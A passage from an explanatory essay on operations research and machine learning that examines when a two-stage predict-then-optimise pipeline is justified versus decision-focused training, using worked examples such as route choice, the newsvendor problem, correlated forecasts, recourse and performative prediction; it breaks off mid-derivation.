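# Predicting first and optimising second: when a two-stage pipeline is justified

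## The two-stage pipeline and the argument about it

Many decisions depend on quantities that are still unknown, such as how long a road will take to drive, how many units of a product customers will buy, or what a share will return next month. In a two-stage pipeline, a machine learning model trained only for accuracy first predicts the unknown quantity from past data. An optimisation algorithm, or optimiser, then searches the allowed actions for the one that would be best if the prediction were correct. This approach is also called predict-then-optimise or estimate-then-optimise.

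*A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) calls the two-stage pipeline the prevailing approach and criticises it, as much research has since 2017. Critics argue that accuracy is the wrong target because a system's users are affected by its decisions, not its forecasts. They propose decision-focused training, which tunes the predictor to minimise the true cost of the decisions its predictions lead to. Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe (2018) argue for this method in *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline*, but they first grant that the pipeline is fine if the predictor is perfect or close to it. It is harder than it looks to say how much that concession covers.

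### From travel times to a route

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, use vehicle routing to introduce the pipeline. A trained model predicts the travel time on every stretch of a road network from current traffic, weather, holidays and the time of day. A solver then finds a near-optimal route for those predicted times. The pipeline may run several times a day.

Suppose a driver can take either a motorway or a back road. On rainy Friday afternoons, the motorway takes 20 minutes four times out of five and 60 minutes the fifth time, when there is an accident, so it averages 28 minutes. The back road always takes 30. A driver who knows only the day and the weather does best on the motorway, and a predictor that outputs 28 minutes for the motorway and 30 for the back road sends her there. A predictor that outputs 10 and 50 also sends her there, although it misses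 the averages by 18 and 20 minutes. A predictor that outputs 31 and 30 is off by only 3 minutes for the motorway and exactly right for the back road, but it sends her down the back road, which takes 2 minutes longer on average. *PolyStepOR* (2026) makes the general point that large errors may leave a decision unchanged, while small ones near the boundary between two decisions can make the outcome much worse.

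In symbols, the decision maker sees features $x$ (the day, the weather) and wants to know parameters $y$ (the travel times). A predictor $f$ turns the features into a guess $\hat{y} = f(x)$. There is a set $Z$ of feasible decisions, here the routes that actually lead to the destination, and a function $C(z, y)$ that gives the cost of decision $z$ when the parameters turn out to be $y$. The optimiser returns

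$$z^*(\hat{y}) = \arg\min_{z \in Z} C(z, \hat{y}),$$

the decision that would be cheapest if the guess were right. The bill that arrives is $C(z^*(\hat{y}), y)$, with the real $y$ in it.

This set-up assumes that the feasible set is known. In *Decision-Focused Learning*, a survey of the field, Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023) note that almost all the work they cover makes the same assumption, because a wrong prediction about a constraint can produce a plan that nobody can carry out.

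Training picks $f$ from a model class, the set of all predictors it can choose from. That might be all straight lines, or all neural networks with a given number of layers and units. The class is well-specified if it contains the true relationship between features and parameters, and misspecified if it does not. In a two-stage pipeline, training picks the member of the class with the lowest prediction loss, a measure of how far predictions are from the observed values. The usual choice for numerical quantities is mean squared error over $n$ past cases:

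$$\min_{f} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \| f(x_i) - y_i \|^2 .$$

Neither the cost function nor the set of feasible decisions appears anywhere in this formula. The whole dispute is about that absence.

There are two ways to score the decision itself. Regret is the expected true cost of the chosen decision minus that of the best decision possible with the same information:

$$\mathbb{E}[C(z,y) \mid x] \; - \; \min_{z' \in Z} \mathbb{E}[C(z',y) \mid x].$$

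Hindsight regret compares the decision with what would have been best had the outcome been known:

$$C(z,y) \; - \; \min_{z' \in Z} C(z',y).$$

On the rainy Friday the motorway has a regret of zero, because it is the best choice given what the driver could know. Its hindsight regret is 30 minutes on accident days and zero otherwise, which averages 6 minutes. The back road has a regret of 2 minutes and an average hindsight regret of 8. The 6-minute gap between the two scores arises because the driver can't foresee accidents, and no predictor limited to these features can remove it. Since the gap is the same for both roads, regret and average hindsight regret rank them the same way.

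Elmachtoub and Grigas call hindsight regret the SPO loss, while Mandi and colleagues simply call it "regret". A predictor that outputs zero cost for everything makes every decision look equally good, so it would score perfectly if ties were broken in its favour. To prevent this, Elmachtoub and Grigas calculate the loss from the worst of the tied decisions.

### Why the pipeline is common

The two-stage pipeline is attractive partly because the tools for it already exist. The first stage is ordinary regression or classification, which any statistics or machine learning library can handle. For the second stage, Elmachtoub and Grigas point out that a commercial solver or a specialised routine such as Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm is enough. Nobody has to write code that connects the two stages during training.

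Training also takes little compute, because it never calls the solver. Decision-focused training in its basic form has to solve a constrained optimisation problem for each training example on every pass, and *Scaling Decision-Focused Learning to Large Problems with Lagrangian Decomposition* (2026) identifies this computational burden as a frequent obstacle to deployment. With 1,000 examples and 100 passes, training requires 100,000 solves. If each takes a second, that is more than a day, and large scheduling problems can take far longer to solve.

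A two-stage pipeline also suits the way organisations divide their work. *RL-PaO* (2026) observes that engineers can tune the two modules independently, and lists microgrid dispatch, inventory management and retail pricing among the uses. *Contextual Decision Making* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a data team supplies scenarios (possible outcomes sampled given the features) and each operational team writes its own costs and constraints. If an objective changes, the forecasting model can stay as it is. However, the paper notes that a new task may alter the uncertainty itself, as when a new price changes the demand the model was supposed to predict. It also acknowledges that for one stable, specialised task, a model built around that task's objective may be especially valuable.

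Constraints also change, sometimes during a negotiation. *PepsiCo Deploys AI-Driven Pricing and Promotion Optimization at Scale* (2026) describes a process in which planners take several promotion calendars to a retailer, collect objections and rerun the optimiser under revised constraints. A predictor tuned to one fixed set of constraints would suit this process poorly.

A forecast made for accuracy also means something on its own, since anyone can check a predicted travel time against a clock. Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017) argue against the pipeline in *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, but they acknowledge that it lets the modeller justify the predictive model without reference to any later use. A predictor tuned only to decisions may lose this advantage. The outputs of 10 and 50 minutes serve the driver well, but they don't tell someone waiting for her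 when she will arrive.

Sometimes the decision maker cannot write down the objective. Abolghasemi (2022), in *The intersection of machine learning with forecasting and optimisation*, mentions non-monetary and judgemental goals, which it is unclear how to include in a training procedure. He also reports that forecasters have long debated whether forecasting is a separate task from decision-making or has no real benefit apart from it.

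These are good reasons, but most of them concern convenience, cost and the division of labour. They do not show that the pipeline leads to good decisions. *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* (2026) says that the sequential approach keeps forecasting and optimisation modular but does not guarantee that a lower forecast loss goes with better operational performance.

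### Where the doubt came from

The objection is older than the current literature. Bengio (1998), in *Using a Financial Training Criterion Rather than a Prediction Criterion*, considered a prediction module that feeds a trading module. Once the predictor has been trained alone until its squared error stops falling, a small change in its parameters no longer changes the error, to first order, but there is no reason why it should leave profit unchanged. So moving the parameters slightly away from the point of least error can usually raise profit. Bengio allowed two exceptions, one where the prediction does not affect the decision and another where the parameters with the least error also happen to be the most profitable. He thought the second unlikely because, in general, neither module can do its part of the job perfectly.

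That argument concerns profit measured on the training data. To see what happens on new data, Bengio ran an experiment with ten years of monthly figures for 35 Canadian stocks. Over a six-year test period, a buy-and-hold portfolio returned 6.8% a year. A small neural network trained to minimise squared error beat that by 2.9 percentage points on average, and one trained on the financial criterion beat it by 7.4 points. During training, profits went up and down while the squared error steadily improved. Some of the gap between the two networks may come from a better trading rule, because the financial training adjusted the rule along with the predictor.

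Eleven years later Kao, Van Roy and Yan (2009), in *Directed Regression*, worked out a case where the answer depends on what the model leaves out. Their predictors are linear, and the cost of a decision is quadratic. One can fit the coefficients by ordinary least squares, which is the two-stage way, or choose them to minimise the cost of the resulting decisions on the training data. Under their assumptions the best coefficients are a weighted average of the two, and the weight on the decision-based ones is

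$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1 + \sigma_w^2 / (N \sigma_\varepsilon^2)},$$

where $N$ is the number of training samples, $\sigma_w$ the size of the noise and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ the influence of relevant features that the model lacks. If nothing relevant is missing, $\lambda$ is zero and plain least squares is optimal. The more the missing features matter, and the more data there is, the closer $\lambda$ comes to one.

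Simulations on synthetic data were consistent with this. With 20 samples and 55 of the 60 relevant features, the blend's excess loss was about 20% lower than that of either pure method. With all 60 features, least squares did as well as the blend.

The current wave began in 2017 with two papers written at about the same time. Donti and colleagues gave the example of an image classifier in a self-driving car, for which mistaking a pedestrian for a tree matters far more than mistaking a rubbish bin for one. They conceded that a "perfect" predictive model would also be optimal for decisions, but argued that all models make errors, so the task should determine which errors to accept. They blamed misspecification in particular. When a model is misspecified, fitting it by a standard criterion such as log-likelihood, which scores a model by the probability it gave to what happened, trades errors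 in one region against errors in another in a way the modeller cannot easily see. They tested their method on stock ordering, electricity scheduling and battery trading. They also called Bengio's paper a philosophical predecessor, and regretted that nearly all the work following it had stayed in finance.

Elmachtoub and Grigas studied problems whose costs are linear in the decision, and illustrated the point with a graph. A driver chooses between two roads using travel times predicted from one feature, with 20 observations to learn from. The true travel times follow curves, but the model can only fit straight lines. The least-squares lines stay close to the data but cross in the wrong place, so the driver picks the slower road over a range of the feature. With lines chosen for low hindsight regret, the driver picks the faster road at every training point, even though the lines look nothing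 like the data.

### The argument of 2018

Wilder and colleagues extended decision-focused training to combinatorial problems, in which the decision is a choice from a finite but often enormous set, such as which applicants to match with which public housing. Their motivating argument is close to that of Donti and colleagues. It is worth taking apart because it names a condition under which the pipeline is acceptable. Spelled out, the premises are these:

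1. Exact predictions give the best decisions.
2. Nearly exact predictions give nearly the best decisions.
3. In complex learning tasks every model makes errors, and training implicitly chooses where they fall.
4. Training that is separate from the optimisation makes this choice without regard to the decision.

Wilder and colleagues concluded that one should train the predictor to improve the resulting decisions, partly because less accurate predictors often led to better decisions in experiments.

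Later authors tend to treat the first premise as too obvious to argue for. *Efficient End-to-End Learning for Decision-Making* (2025) introduces it with "clearly". Abolghasemi adds a condition that the others omit, that the optimisation problem must itself be a correct model of the situation. It is also unclear what an exact prediction would be on the rainy Friday. Nobody could have known in advance whether the motorway would take 20 minutes or 60, yet the figure of 28, which is always wrong, led to the best decision available.

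Wilder and colleagues write that the two-stage process "is justified when the predictive model is perfect, or near-so", but the only reason they give is that completely accurate predictions produce the best decisions. This supports the claim for perfect models but not for nearly perfect ones. In the two-road example, a small error did only a little harm, since a prediction that was off by 3 minutes made the driver's trip 2 minutes longer. Whether this holds in general depends on the cost function and the available decisions.

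The word "when" makes a near-perfect model sufficient to justify the pipeline, but not necessary. Even if models are never near-perfect in hard tasks, the pipeline may still be justified there. Ruling it out would require "only when".

The claim that the pipeline is justified "only when" the model is nearly perfect goes further than Wilder and colleagues did, and it does not follow from their premises. A model trained without regard to the decision can still make errors that do no harm, as the predictor with 10 and 50 minutes did. Calling the pipeline unjustified also implies that another method would do better with the same data and reasonable resources. Defending "only when" would require showing this for every model that falls well short of perfect.

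The theorem of Kao and colleagues contradicts the claim that the two-stage method is justified only when predictions are near-perfect. In their setting, which has linear predictors and quadratic costs, least squares gives the best coefficients when no relevant feature is missing, however noisy the data are. Coefficients estimated from 20 noisy samples will not predict anything near-perfectly, but the two-stage method is still the right one to use. This one family of problems is enough to show that near-perfect prediction can be sufficient for the two-stage method without being necessary.

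## What a perfect prediction has to predict

Whether exact predictions give the best decisions depends on what an exact prediction is. On the rainy Friday, a perfect predictor might output the realised travel time, which for the motorway would be 20 minutes four times out of five and 60 minutes otherwise. It might output the conditional mean, the average travel time given the day and the weather, which is always 28 minutes. Or it might output the full conditional distribution, meaning every possible travel time and its probability.

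If the predictor outputs the realised outcome, the premise holds because the optimiser then finds the decision with the lowest true cost. This is true for any cost function and any constraints. But the features rarely determine the outcome, so a concession limited to this kind of perfect prediction would apply to almost no real system.

The full conditional distribution also leads to the best decision, provided the optimiser uses all of it. The optimiser has to minimise the expected cost $\mathbb{E}[C(z,y) \mid x]$ rather than the cost under a single prediction, and the resulting decision has zero regret by definition. However, Schutte, Veviurko and colleagues (2025), in *Sufficient Decision Proxies for Decision-Focused Learning*, point out that a distribution is harder to estimate than its mean and that the resulting optimisation problem is harder to solve. In one experiment in *Decision-Focused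 Bias Correction for Fluid Approximation* (Er and Liu, 2025), reaching the same final cost took roughly 20 times as much training data with a method that used sampled demand as with one that forecast a single well-chosen number per period.

The conditional mean is what ordinary training aims at. For any guess $a$,

$$\mathbb{E}[(y-a)^2 \mid x] = \mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) + (\mathbb{E}[y \mid x] - a)^2 ,$$

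and the guess affects only the last term, which is zero when $a$ is the conditional mean. So with a well-specified model class and unlimited data, minimising squared error produces the conditional mean. This is the most a standard two-stage pipeline can hope for, and it is not always enough.

### When the mean is enough

Suppose the cost is linear in the unknown quantities, so that $C(z,y) = a(z) + b(z)^\top y$. The functions $a$ and $b$ can depend on the decision in any way at all. Suppose also that the feasible set $Z$ is the same whatever happens. Then, for every decision $z$,

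$$\mathbb{E}[C(z,y) \mid x] = a(z) + b(z)^\top \mathbb{E}[y \mid x] = C(z, \mathbb{E}[y \mid x]).$$

The left side is the true expected cost of the decision. The right side is the cost the optimiser computes when it treats the conditional mean as the true value. Since the two sides are equal for every $z$, the same decision minimises both, and the pipeline has zero regret.

The proof also covers choices from a finite set, because it doesn't require the decisions to form a continuous range. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning: When and Why Traditional Prediction Models Fail*, lists shortest paths, matching, ranking and network flows among the problems of this type. Liu also shows that no prediction gives lower average hindsight regret than the mean. Any other prediction adds exactly the regret it would have if the mean were the true outcome.

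Nothing about the distribution matters except its mean. If accidents happened one time in twenty but stretched the trip to 180 minutes, the motorway would still average 28 minutes and would still be the right choice. Correlations between roads don't matter either. Rain may slow every road in the city at once, but a route's travel time is the sum of the times on its stretches, and the mean of a sum is the sum of the means.

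This changes when the driver cares about something other than average time. Suppose she has to catch a train that leaves in 35 minutes, and missing it is as bad as 100 extra minutes of driving. The predicted times, 28 minutes by the motorway and 30 by the back road, are exact conditional means. She would catch the train at either predicted time, so the optimiser picks the motorway. But on the motorway she would miss the train one time in five, which adds an expected penalty of 20 minutes and brings the total to 48, compared with 30 for the back road.

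Linearity is sufficient but not necessary. With a cost of $(z-y)^2$, the expected cost is $(z - \mathbb{E}[y \mid x])^2$ plus the variance of $y$. The decision $z$ does not affect the variance, so the mean still leads to the best choice. This is why least squares could be optimal for the quadratic costs that Kao and colleagues studied.

### Ordering stock before demand is known

The classic case in which the mean fails is the newsvendor problem, where a seller has to order stock before knowing the demand. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 0 or 100, each unsold unit costs 1, and each unit short costs 9. The conditional mean is 50, so the optimiser orders 50, because that order would cost nothing if demand were 50.

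Demand is never 50, though. Half the time the seller has 50 units left over, which costs 50, and half the time she is 50 units short, which costs 450, so her expected cost is 250. If she orders 100 instead, she has 100 units left over half the time, which costs 100, and no loss otherwise, so her expected cost is 50. Her prediction of the mean is exact, but ordering that amount costs her five times as much as necessary.

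The best order follows from asking whether one more unit is worth it. Let $h$ be the cost of an unsold unit, $b$ the cost of a unit short, and $F(q)$ the probability that demand is at most $q$. If the seller raises her order from $q$ to $q+1$, the extra unit goes unsold with probability $F(q)$ and prevents a shortage with probability $1 - F(q)$. The expected change in cost is

$$h\,F(q) - b\,(1 - F(q)),$$

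which is negative as long as $F(q) < b/(b+h)$. She should therefore stop at the smallest $q$ for which

$$F(q) \ge \frac{b}{b+h}.$$

The best order is the $b/(b+h)$ quantile of demand. With $b = 9$ and $h = 1$, this is the 0.9 quantile, the smallest order that covers demand at least 90% of the time. Here $F(q)$ is 0.5 for every order from 0 to 99 and 1 at 100, so the best order is 100.

The two-point distribution exaggerates the loss, but a loss can also occur under other distributions. If demand is spread evenly between 0 and 100, the mean is still 50 and the rule gives 90. Ordering 50 then has an expected cost of 125, against 45 for ordering 90.

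A point forecast of the quantile works in this problem. A predictor can learn it from a loss that assigns a penalty of 9 to each unit of underprediction and 1 to each unit of overprediction. Because the seller orders exactly what the model predicts, this loss is also her actual cost, so training for accuracy is the same as decision-focused training. But the forecast now depends on the costs. If the cost of an unsold unit rose to 10, the best order would fall to 0 and she would have to retrain the model. With a forecast of the whole distribution, she would only have to recalculate the order, though she would depend on the distribution being right.

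Many organisations plug in the mean anyway. According to Er and Liu, models for staffing call centres and hospitals commonly replace random arrivals with the average arrival rate, and this often performs well when demand varies little. The error disappears as the system grows if the variance stays bounded, but it can be substantial in small systems with erratic demand.

### Multiplying two predictions

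A failure that is easier to overlook arises when the objective multiplies two predicted quantities. For example, a delivery company might weight each route's travel time by its number of orders, using one model to predict travel times and another to predict demand. *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (Cameron, Hartford and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when both models output exact conditional means.

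Suppose it rains on half of all days, and neither model has the weather as a feature. On dry days there are 10 orders and the city route takes 10 minutes. On wet days there are 30 orders and it takes 30 minutes. The ring road always takes 22. The company has to choose one route for all days. Mean demand is 20 orders and the mean time on the city route is 20 minutes, so the pipeline computes a cost of 20 × 20 = 400 for the city route and 20 × 22 = 440 for the ring road. It picks the city route, whose true average cost is

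$$\tfrac{1}{2}(10 \times 10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(30 \times 30) = 500 .$$

The missing 100 is the covariance of demand and travel time, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. The mean of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance, and separate forecasts of the two means contain no information about the covariance.

Cameron and colleagues study costs of the form $\sum_i \gamma(u_i, v_i) f_i(z)$ plus a constant, where $\gamma$ combines two unknowns and $f_i$ is any function of the decision. They prove that the two-stage pipeline is optimal if $\gamma$ is linear, or if $\gamma$ is a product and the two unknowns are independent given the features (Theorem 3.8). They also prove that for any nonlinear $\gamma$, there is some distribution and some optimisation problem on which the pipeline does worse than the best decision (Theorem 3.7). The proof starts from a distribution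 for which the mean of $\gamma$ differs from $\gamma$ of the means. It then adds a second option whose cost is certain and lies between those two values, so the pipeline ranks the two options in the wrong order.

For products, the loss can grow without limit. In the construction behind Theorem 3.4, the decision maker repeatedly chooses between two options, each of which adds the product of two unknowns to a total to be minimised. The unknowns for one option are either 0 and $N$ or $N$ and 0, with equal chance, so their product is always zero. But each has a mean of $N/2$, so the pipeline estimates the product as $N^2/4$. The unknowns for the other option are both certain and slightly below $N/2$, so the pipeline picks this option every time and adds nearly $N^2/4$ to the total. Over $d$ such choices the excess comes to about $dN^2/4$ (the paper prints $dN^2/8$, which doesn't affect the argument),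 while the best plan's total is only the fixed constant. With $N = 10$, certain values of 4.9 and a constant of 100, the pipeline's total is 3.4 times the optimum for 10 choices and 241 times for 1,000.

These results show that the pipeline can fail even when its models are perfect. But they are worst cases, and they apply to a pipeline that predicts the two factors separately. The delivery company could instead train a single model, purely for accuracy, to predict orders multiplied by minutes. The model would output 500 for the city route and 440 for the ring road, so the optimiser would pick the ring road. Or the company could add the weather as a feature, so that demand and travel time no longer vary together once the features are known. Using the city route on dry days and the ring road on wet ones would then reduce the average cost to 380. Both remedies are still two-stage pipelines.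 Cameron and colleagues mention finding the right features as a solution, but warn that sources of correlation are plentiful and hard to discover.

Their simulation fits this reading. They placed one facility to serve 20 customers and made demand correlate with travel times for half of the possible sites. Decision-focused training did as well as an optimal benchmark at every level of correlation, but that benchmark simply averaged the product of demand and travel time over the training data. The pipeline with separate forecasts matched them both when the correlation was zero and fell further behind as the correlation became more positive. When the correlation was negative, the pipeline badly overestimated the costs but still tended to pick the right site, because the errors didn't change the ranking.

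All of these data were synthetic, because no public dataset could be found with the raw inputs of a working pipeline. The paper does cite published systems for bus routes, ride-sharing and car supply chains that multiply demand by a travel time or cost without controlling for weather or season. How much those systems lose as a result is unknown.

### When no single forecast will do

The newsvendor problem can be solved by predicting a single number, though that number isn't the mean. In some other problems, no single number works. Liu classifies problems by where the unknown quantity appears in them and by whether the decision maker can act again after learning it (called recourse in operations research).

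If the unknowns are prices that multiply a decision made in advance, and the constraints are fixed, the conditional mean is sufficient by the proof above. If the unknowns are limits in the constraints, using the mean can produce a plan that cannot be carried out. Suppose a shop is equally likely to have free storage space for 80 or 120 units. An order of 100 units matches the average space, but half the time it will not fit. The planner therefore has to decide how often a plan may fail, or what happens when it does.

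Hu, Lee and Lee (2023), in *Two-Stage Predict+Optimize for Mixed Integer Linear Programs with Unknown Parameters in Constraints*, take the second course. They treat the order as a soft commitment, which the shop can change for a surcharge once it knows how much space it has. (The "two-stage" in their title refers to this commitment and correction, not to separate training.)

Recourse creates a difficulty of its own even when only prices are uncertain. Suppose the driver has a third option on the rainy Friday. For 3 extra minutes she can go by way of a junction where a sign shows whether there has been an accident, and choose her road there. She would then take the motorway on clear days and the back road on accident days, for an average of

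$$3 + 0.8 \times 20 + 0.2 \times 30 = 25 \text{ minutes},$$

which beats the motorway's 28. But an optimiser working from the mean times of 28 and 30 computes 3 + 28 = 31 for the junction and rejects it. Changing the forecast doesn't help. Whatever two travel times the model predicts, going straight to the faster road is 3 minutes quicker than going there via the junction. The sign is only worth something to a driver who doesn't know what it will show, and a point forecast leaves no room for not knowing.

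Schutte and colleagues prove that some point forecast leads to the best decision if every feasible decision is optimal for at least one value of the unknowns. When the best decision is not optimal for any single value, as with the junction, no point forecast leads to it.

They illustrate the problem with an investor who splits her money each year between a bank that pays 5% and shares whose return is equally likely to be anything from −100% to +170%. She wants the highest long-run growth rate. Given any single forecast of the return, the optimiser puts everything in shares if the forecast is above 5% and everything in the bank if it is below. If the forecast is the mean return, 35%, it chooses shares, and her capital shrinks by about 0.7% a year in the long run. The best split puts about 46.5% in the bank, and her capital then grows by about 13% a year.

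Uncertain limits combined with recourse produce the same effect. In an example from Er and Liu, a manager buys service capacity before knowing who will need it. Three customers will arrive, either all of type 1 or all of type 2, with equal probability. Two specialised units, one for each type, cost 9 in total, while a flexible unit that can serve either type costs 6. Leaving a customer unserved costs 30 or 32, depending on the type. The best plan is to buy three flexible units for 18, which covers both cases. But if the manager knew how many customers of each type were coming, specialised units would always be cheaper, so a plan based on a point forecast never includes flexible ones.

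The mean forecast is 1.5 customers of each type. With this forecast, the manager buys 1.5 units of each kind of specialised capacity for 13.5 and then turns away half of whichever group arrives, for a total expected cost of 60. A forecast of three customers of each type would be much more useful, even though three of each never arrive together, because it lowers the cost to 27.

Schutte and colleagues separate the lowest possible expected cost, the lowest cost that any point forecast can lead to, and the cost of using the conditional mean. The four worked examples differ in which of these coincide:

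| Problem | What is unknown | Lowest possible cost | With the best point forecast | With the conditional mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two roads | Cost of a decision made in advance | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Newsvendor | Limit on sales | 50 | 50 | 250 |
| Junction with a sign | Cost of a later decision | 25 | 28 | 28 |
| Service capacity | Limits on a later decision | 18 | 27 | 60 |

If the model still outputs a single forecast, decision-focused training can at best move a system from the last column to the one before it. At the junction, this gains nothing. Reaching the lowest possible cost requires more than a single forecast, though not always the whole distribution. Schutte and colleagues let the model output several scenarios, which the optimiser weights equally, and report strong results with as few as two. In the service-capacity example, two scenarios describe the situation completely.

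Telling which problems have a usable point forecast takes some care. A 2024 theorem by Homem-de-Mello and colleagues guarantees one for a common class of problems with recourse, but Schutte and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail when some of the limits are fixed instead of random.

In a simplified version of their counterexample, a buyer will need either two different items or neither, with equal chance. The items cost 4 each in advance, and she can return them for 3 each. She can also buy them as a bundle for 7 with no refund, or wait and pay 7 per item. Her best plan is to buy the items separately in advance. She pays 8 and has an even chance of getting 6 back, so her expected cost is 5. A forecast that she will need both items leads her to buy the bundle, and a forecast that she will need neither leads her to buy nothing in advance. Either plan has an expected cost of 7. Both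 forecasts miss the best plan because refunds, like flexible capacity and road signs, have no value in a calculation that assumes the future is known.

### When the decision changes the outcome

So far the decision has not affected the unknown quantities. The driver's choice of road, for example, doesn't cause accidents. But in pricing, medicine and much of economic policy, the decision is meant to change the outcome. A model can then predict past data perfectly and still be wrong about what would happen under the actions the optimiser considers.

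A hypothetical ice-cream stall has always charged 3 on hot days, when it sells 200 portions, and 2 on cool days, when it sells 100. A model that predicts sales from the price alone fits this history without error. An optimiser that uses the model to set the price for a cool day will choose 3, with a predicted revenue of 600. The stall might sell only 50 portions at that price and take 150, less than the 200 it would have earned by charging 2. Adding temperature as a feature removes the false pattern that higher prices raise sales, but the stall has never charged 3 on a cool day, so its history doesn't show how many portions it would sell. Two models can both fit every past sale and still give very different predictions for that case. To compare prices, the optimiser needs a correct prediction of the sales each price would cause.

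Sometimes a forecast changes the outcome it predicts. Researchers call this performative prediction, after a framework introduced by Perdomo and colleagues. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a predictive model as an intervention that causally affects the outcome, and gives the example of the property company Zillow, whose price predictions affect what houses sell for. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued long before machine learning that any authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it was trying to predict and so invalidate itself.

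Morgenstern's conclusion was too strong. Suppose a radio station forecasts the travel time on a motorway, and each extra minute in the forecast keeps away enough drivers to shorten the actual trip by a minute. A forecast of 20 minutes produces a trip of 40, and a forecast of 40 produces a trip of 20, but a forecast of 30 produces a trip of 30 and so comes true. *Performative Prediction* recounts how economists showed that such a forecast exists in principle whenever the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) adds that we can always efficiently find predictions that are calibrated even though they influence outcomes. Predictions are calibrated if, among all cases that received the same prediction, the outcomes agree with it on average.

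The same paper cautions that such predictions are not always desirable, since a forecast can be accurate because it caused a bad result. It can also be inaccurate because it prevented one. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of medical risk scores, where a timely prediction is often meant to prevent the illness. If a warning leads to treatment and the patient stays well, the warning counts as an error in the data.

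Retraining on new data may not help, because the new data reflect the old decisions. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a loop in which developers optimise a model, its deployment shifts the data, and they optimise it again. The newsvendor can fall into a similar loop if she records her sales instead of the true demand. She starts by ordering the mean, 50. When 100 customers come, she records only 50 sales, so her average recorded sales are 25. She orders 25 next, and the new average is 12.5. Repeated often enough, this takes her order down to zero. The model then predicts the realised outcome, zero sales, without error, but the expected cost is 450, the highest for any order between 0 and 100.

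## How close to perfect a prediction must be

The pipeline works best when costs are linear, the feasible set is fixed, the decision does not affect the outcome, and the predictor aims at the conditional mean. Even then, a real predictor will miss that mean by some amount. The second premise of the 2018 argument was that nearly exact predictions give nearly the best decisions. Whether this holds depends partly on how one measures "nearly".

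The usual accuracy scores are a poor guide because they compare predictions with outcomes, not with the conditional means, which nobody observes. On the rainy Friday, even a predictor that always outputs the exact mean of 28 minutes for the motorway has a root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) of 16 minutes, entirely because of accidents. A predictor that outputs 31 minutes, and so makes the driver choose the wrong road, has a root mean squared error of 16.3 minutes. A few dozen Fridays of test data would hardly separate the two scores. "Near-perfect" therefore has to mean near the conditional mean, and "error" below means the distance from it.

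### The most an error can cost

Let $c$ be the true mean costs and $\hat{c}$ the predicted ones. Let $z^*$ be the best decision under $c$, and $\hat{z}$ the decision the optimiser picks because it is best under $\hat{c}$. The expected cost of a decision $z$ is $c^\top z$. For a route, $z$ has a 1 for every stretch of road on the route and a 0 for every other stretch, so $c^\top z$ adds up the travel times. The regret is

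$$c^\top \hat{z} - c^\top z^* = (c - \hat{c})^\top (\hat{z} - z^*) + \hat{c}^\top (\hat{z} - z^*).$$

The last term cannot be positive, because no decision is cheaper than $\hat{z}$ under the predicted costs. Dropping it and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, gives

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \|c - \hat{c}\| \, \|\hat{z} - z^*\| \;\le\; \|c - \hat{c}\| \cdot \mathrm{diam}(Z),$$

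where the diameter of $Z$ is the greatest distance between any two feasible decisions. Liu proves the bound this way. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, give a version for averages over many cases, in which average regret is at most $2B$ times the average prediction error and $B$ is a limit on the length of any feasible decision.

The second premise is therefore true for linear problems, because the regret goes to zero as the error does. Suppose two routes have true costs of 10 and 11, and the predictor overestimates the first by 0.6 and underestimates the second by 0.6. The predictions are 10.6 and 10.4, so the optimiser picks the worse route and the driver loses 1. The bound allows a loss of 1.2. If the second route's true cost were 11.19, the same errors would still swap the two and the loss would be 1.19. The loss can be arbitrarily close to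 1.2, so no tighter bound could cover every case.

The bound is less comforting in large problems. Suppose two routes across a city have 20 stretches each, with none in common, and the predictor is off by half a minute on every stretch. The bound is then 20 minutes. But the loss can only get that high if the predictor underestimates every stretch of one route and overestimates every stretch of the other. If the errors are independent they mostly cancel, and the comparison between the routes is typically off by about 3 minutes. (In plans with many steps, errors can also build up over time.)

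A similar argument works without linearity. Suppose that for every decision, the cost computed from the prediction is within $\delta$ of the true expected cost. Then the true cost of $\hat{z}$ is at most $\delta$ above its computed cost, its computed cost is no higher than that of $z^*$, and the computed cost of $z^*$ is at most $\delta$ above its true cost. The regret is therefore at most $2\delta$ for any cost function and feasible set.

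The error in the costs has to be small, though, and a small prediction error doesn't guarantee that when the cost function has jumps. Suppose the driver has a train to catch in 35 minutes and, for simplicity, that travel times never vary. The motorway takes 35.1 minutes and the back road 34.9. A predictor that is right about the back road but puts the motorway at 34.8 minutes is off by 18 seconds. The optimiser picks the motorway and she misses the train, at a cost of 100 minutes. Even a smaller error could make her miss it, because the true times could lie even closer to the deadline, so the second premise is false in this case.

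### Errors that cost nothing

Most prediction errors worsen the decision far less than the bound allows. If two routes cost 10 and 30, and the predictor overestimates the first by 9 and underestimates the second by 9, the predictions are 19 and 21, so the optimiser still picks the cheaper route.

Each possible pair of route costs can be plotted as a point on a plane. The diagonal, where the two routes cost the same, divides the plane into two regions, and a different route costs less in each. Problems with more options have more regions, each containing all the cost vectors that share one best decision. Liu explains that when the costs are linear and the feasible set has flat sides, the regions are cones that meet at the origin, one for each corner of the feasible set.

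A prediction in the same cone as the true mean has no regret, however far away it is. A prediction in another cone leads to that cone's decision, and the regret is the difference in true cost between that decision and the optimal one. Regret is therefore constant inside each cone and jumps at the borders. Liu also proves that enlarging an error without changing its direction can never reduce the regret.

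Because the regions are cones, multiplying every prediction by the same positive number never changes the decision. A navigation system that overestimates every travel time by 50% would do badly on any accuracy score but still pick the fastest route. According to Liu, measures of distance between whole distributions can also show a large error when the decision is unaffected. A change of any size leaves the decision the same if it keeps all the costs inside one region.

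What matters is how the error compares with the distance to the nearest border. If $z_j$ is the corner that the optimiser picks and $z_k$ stands for any other corner, that distance is

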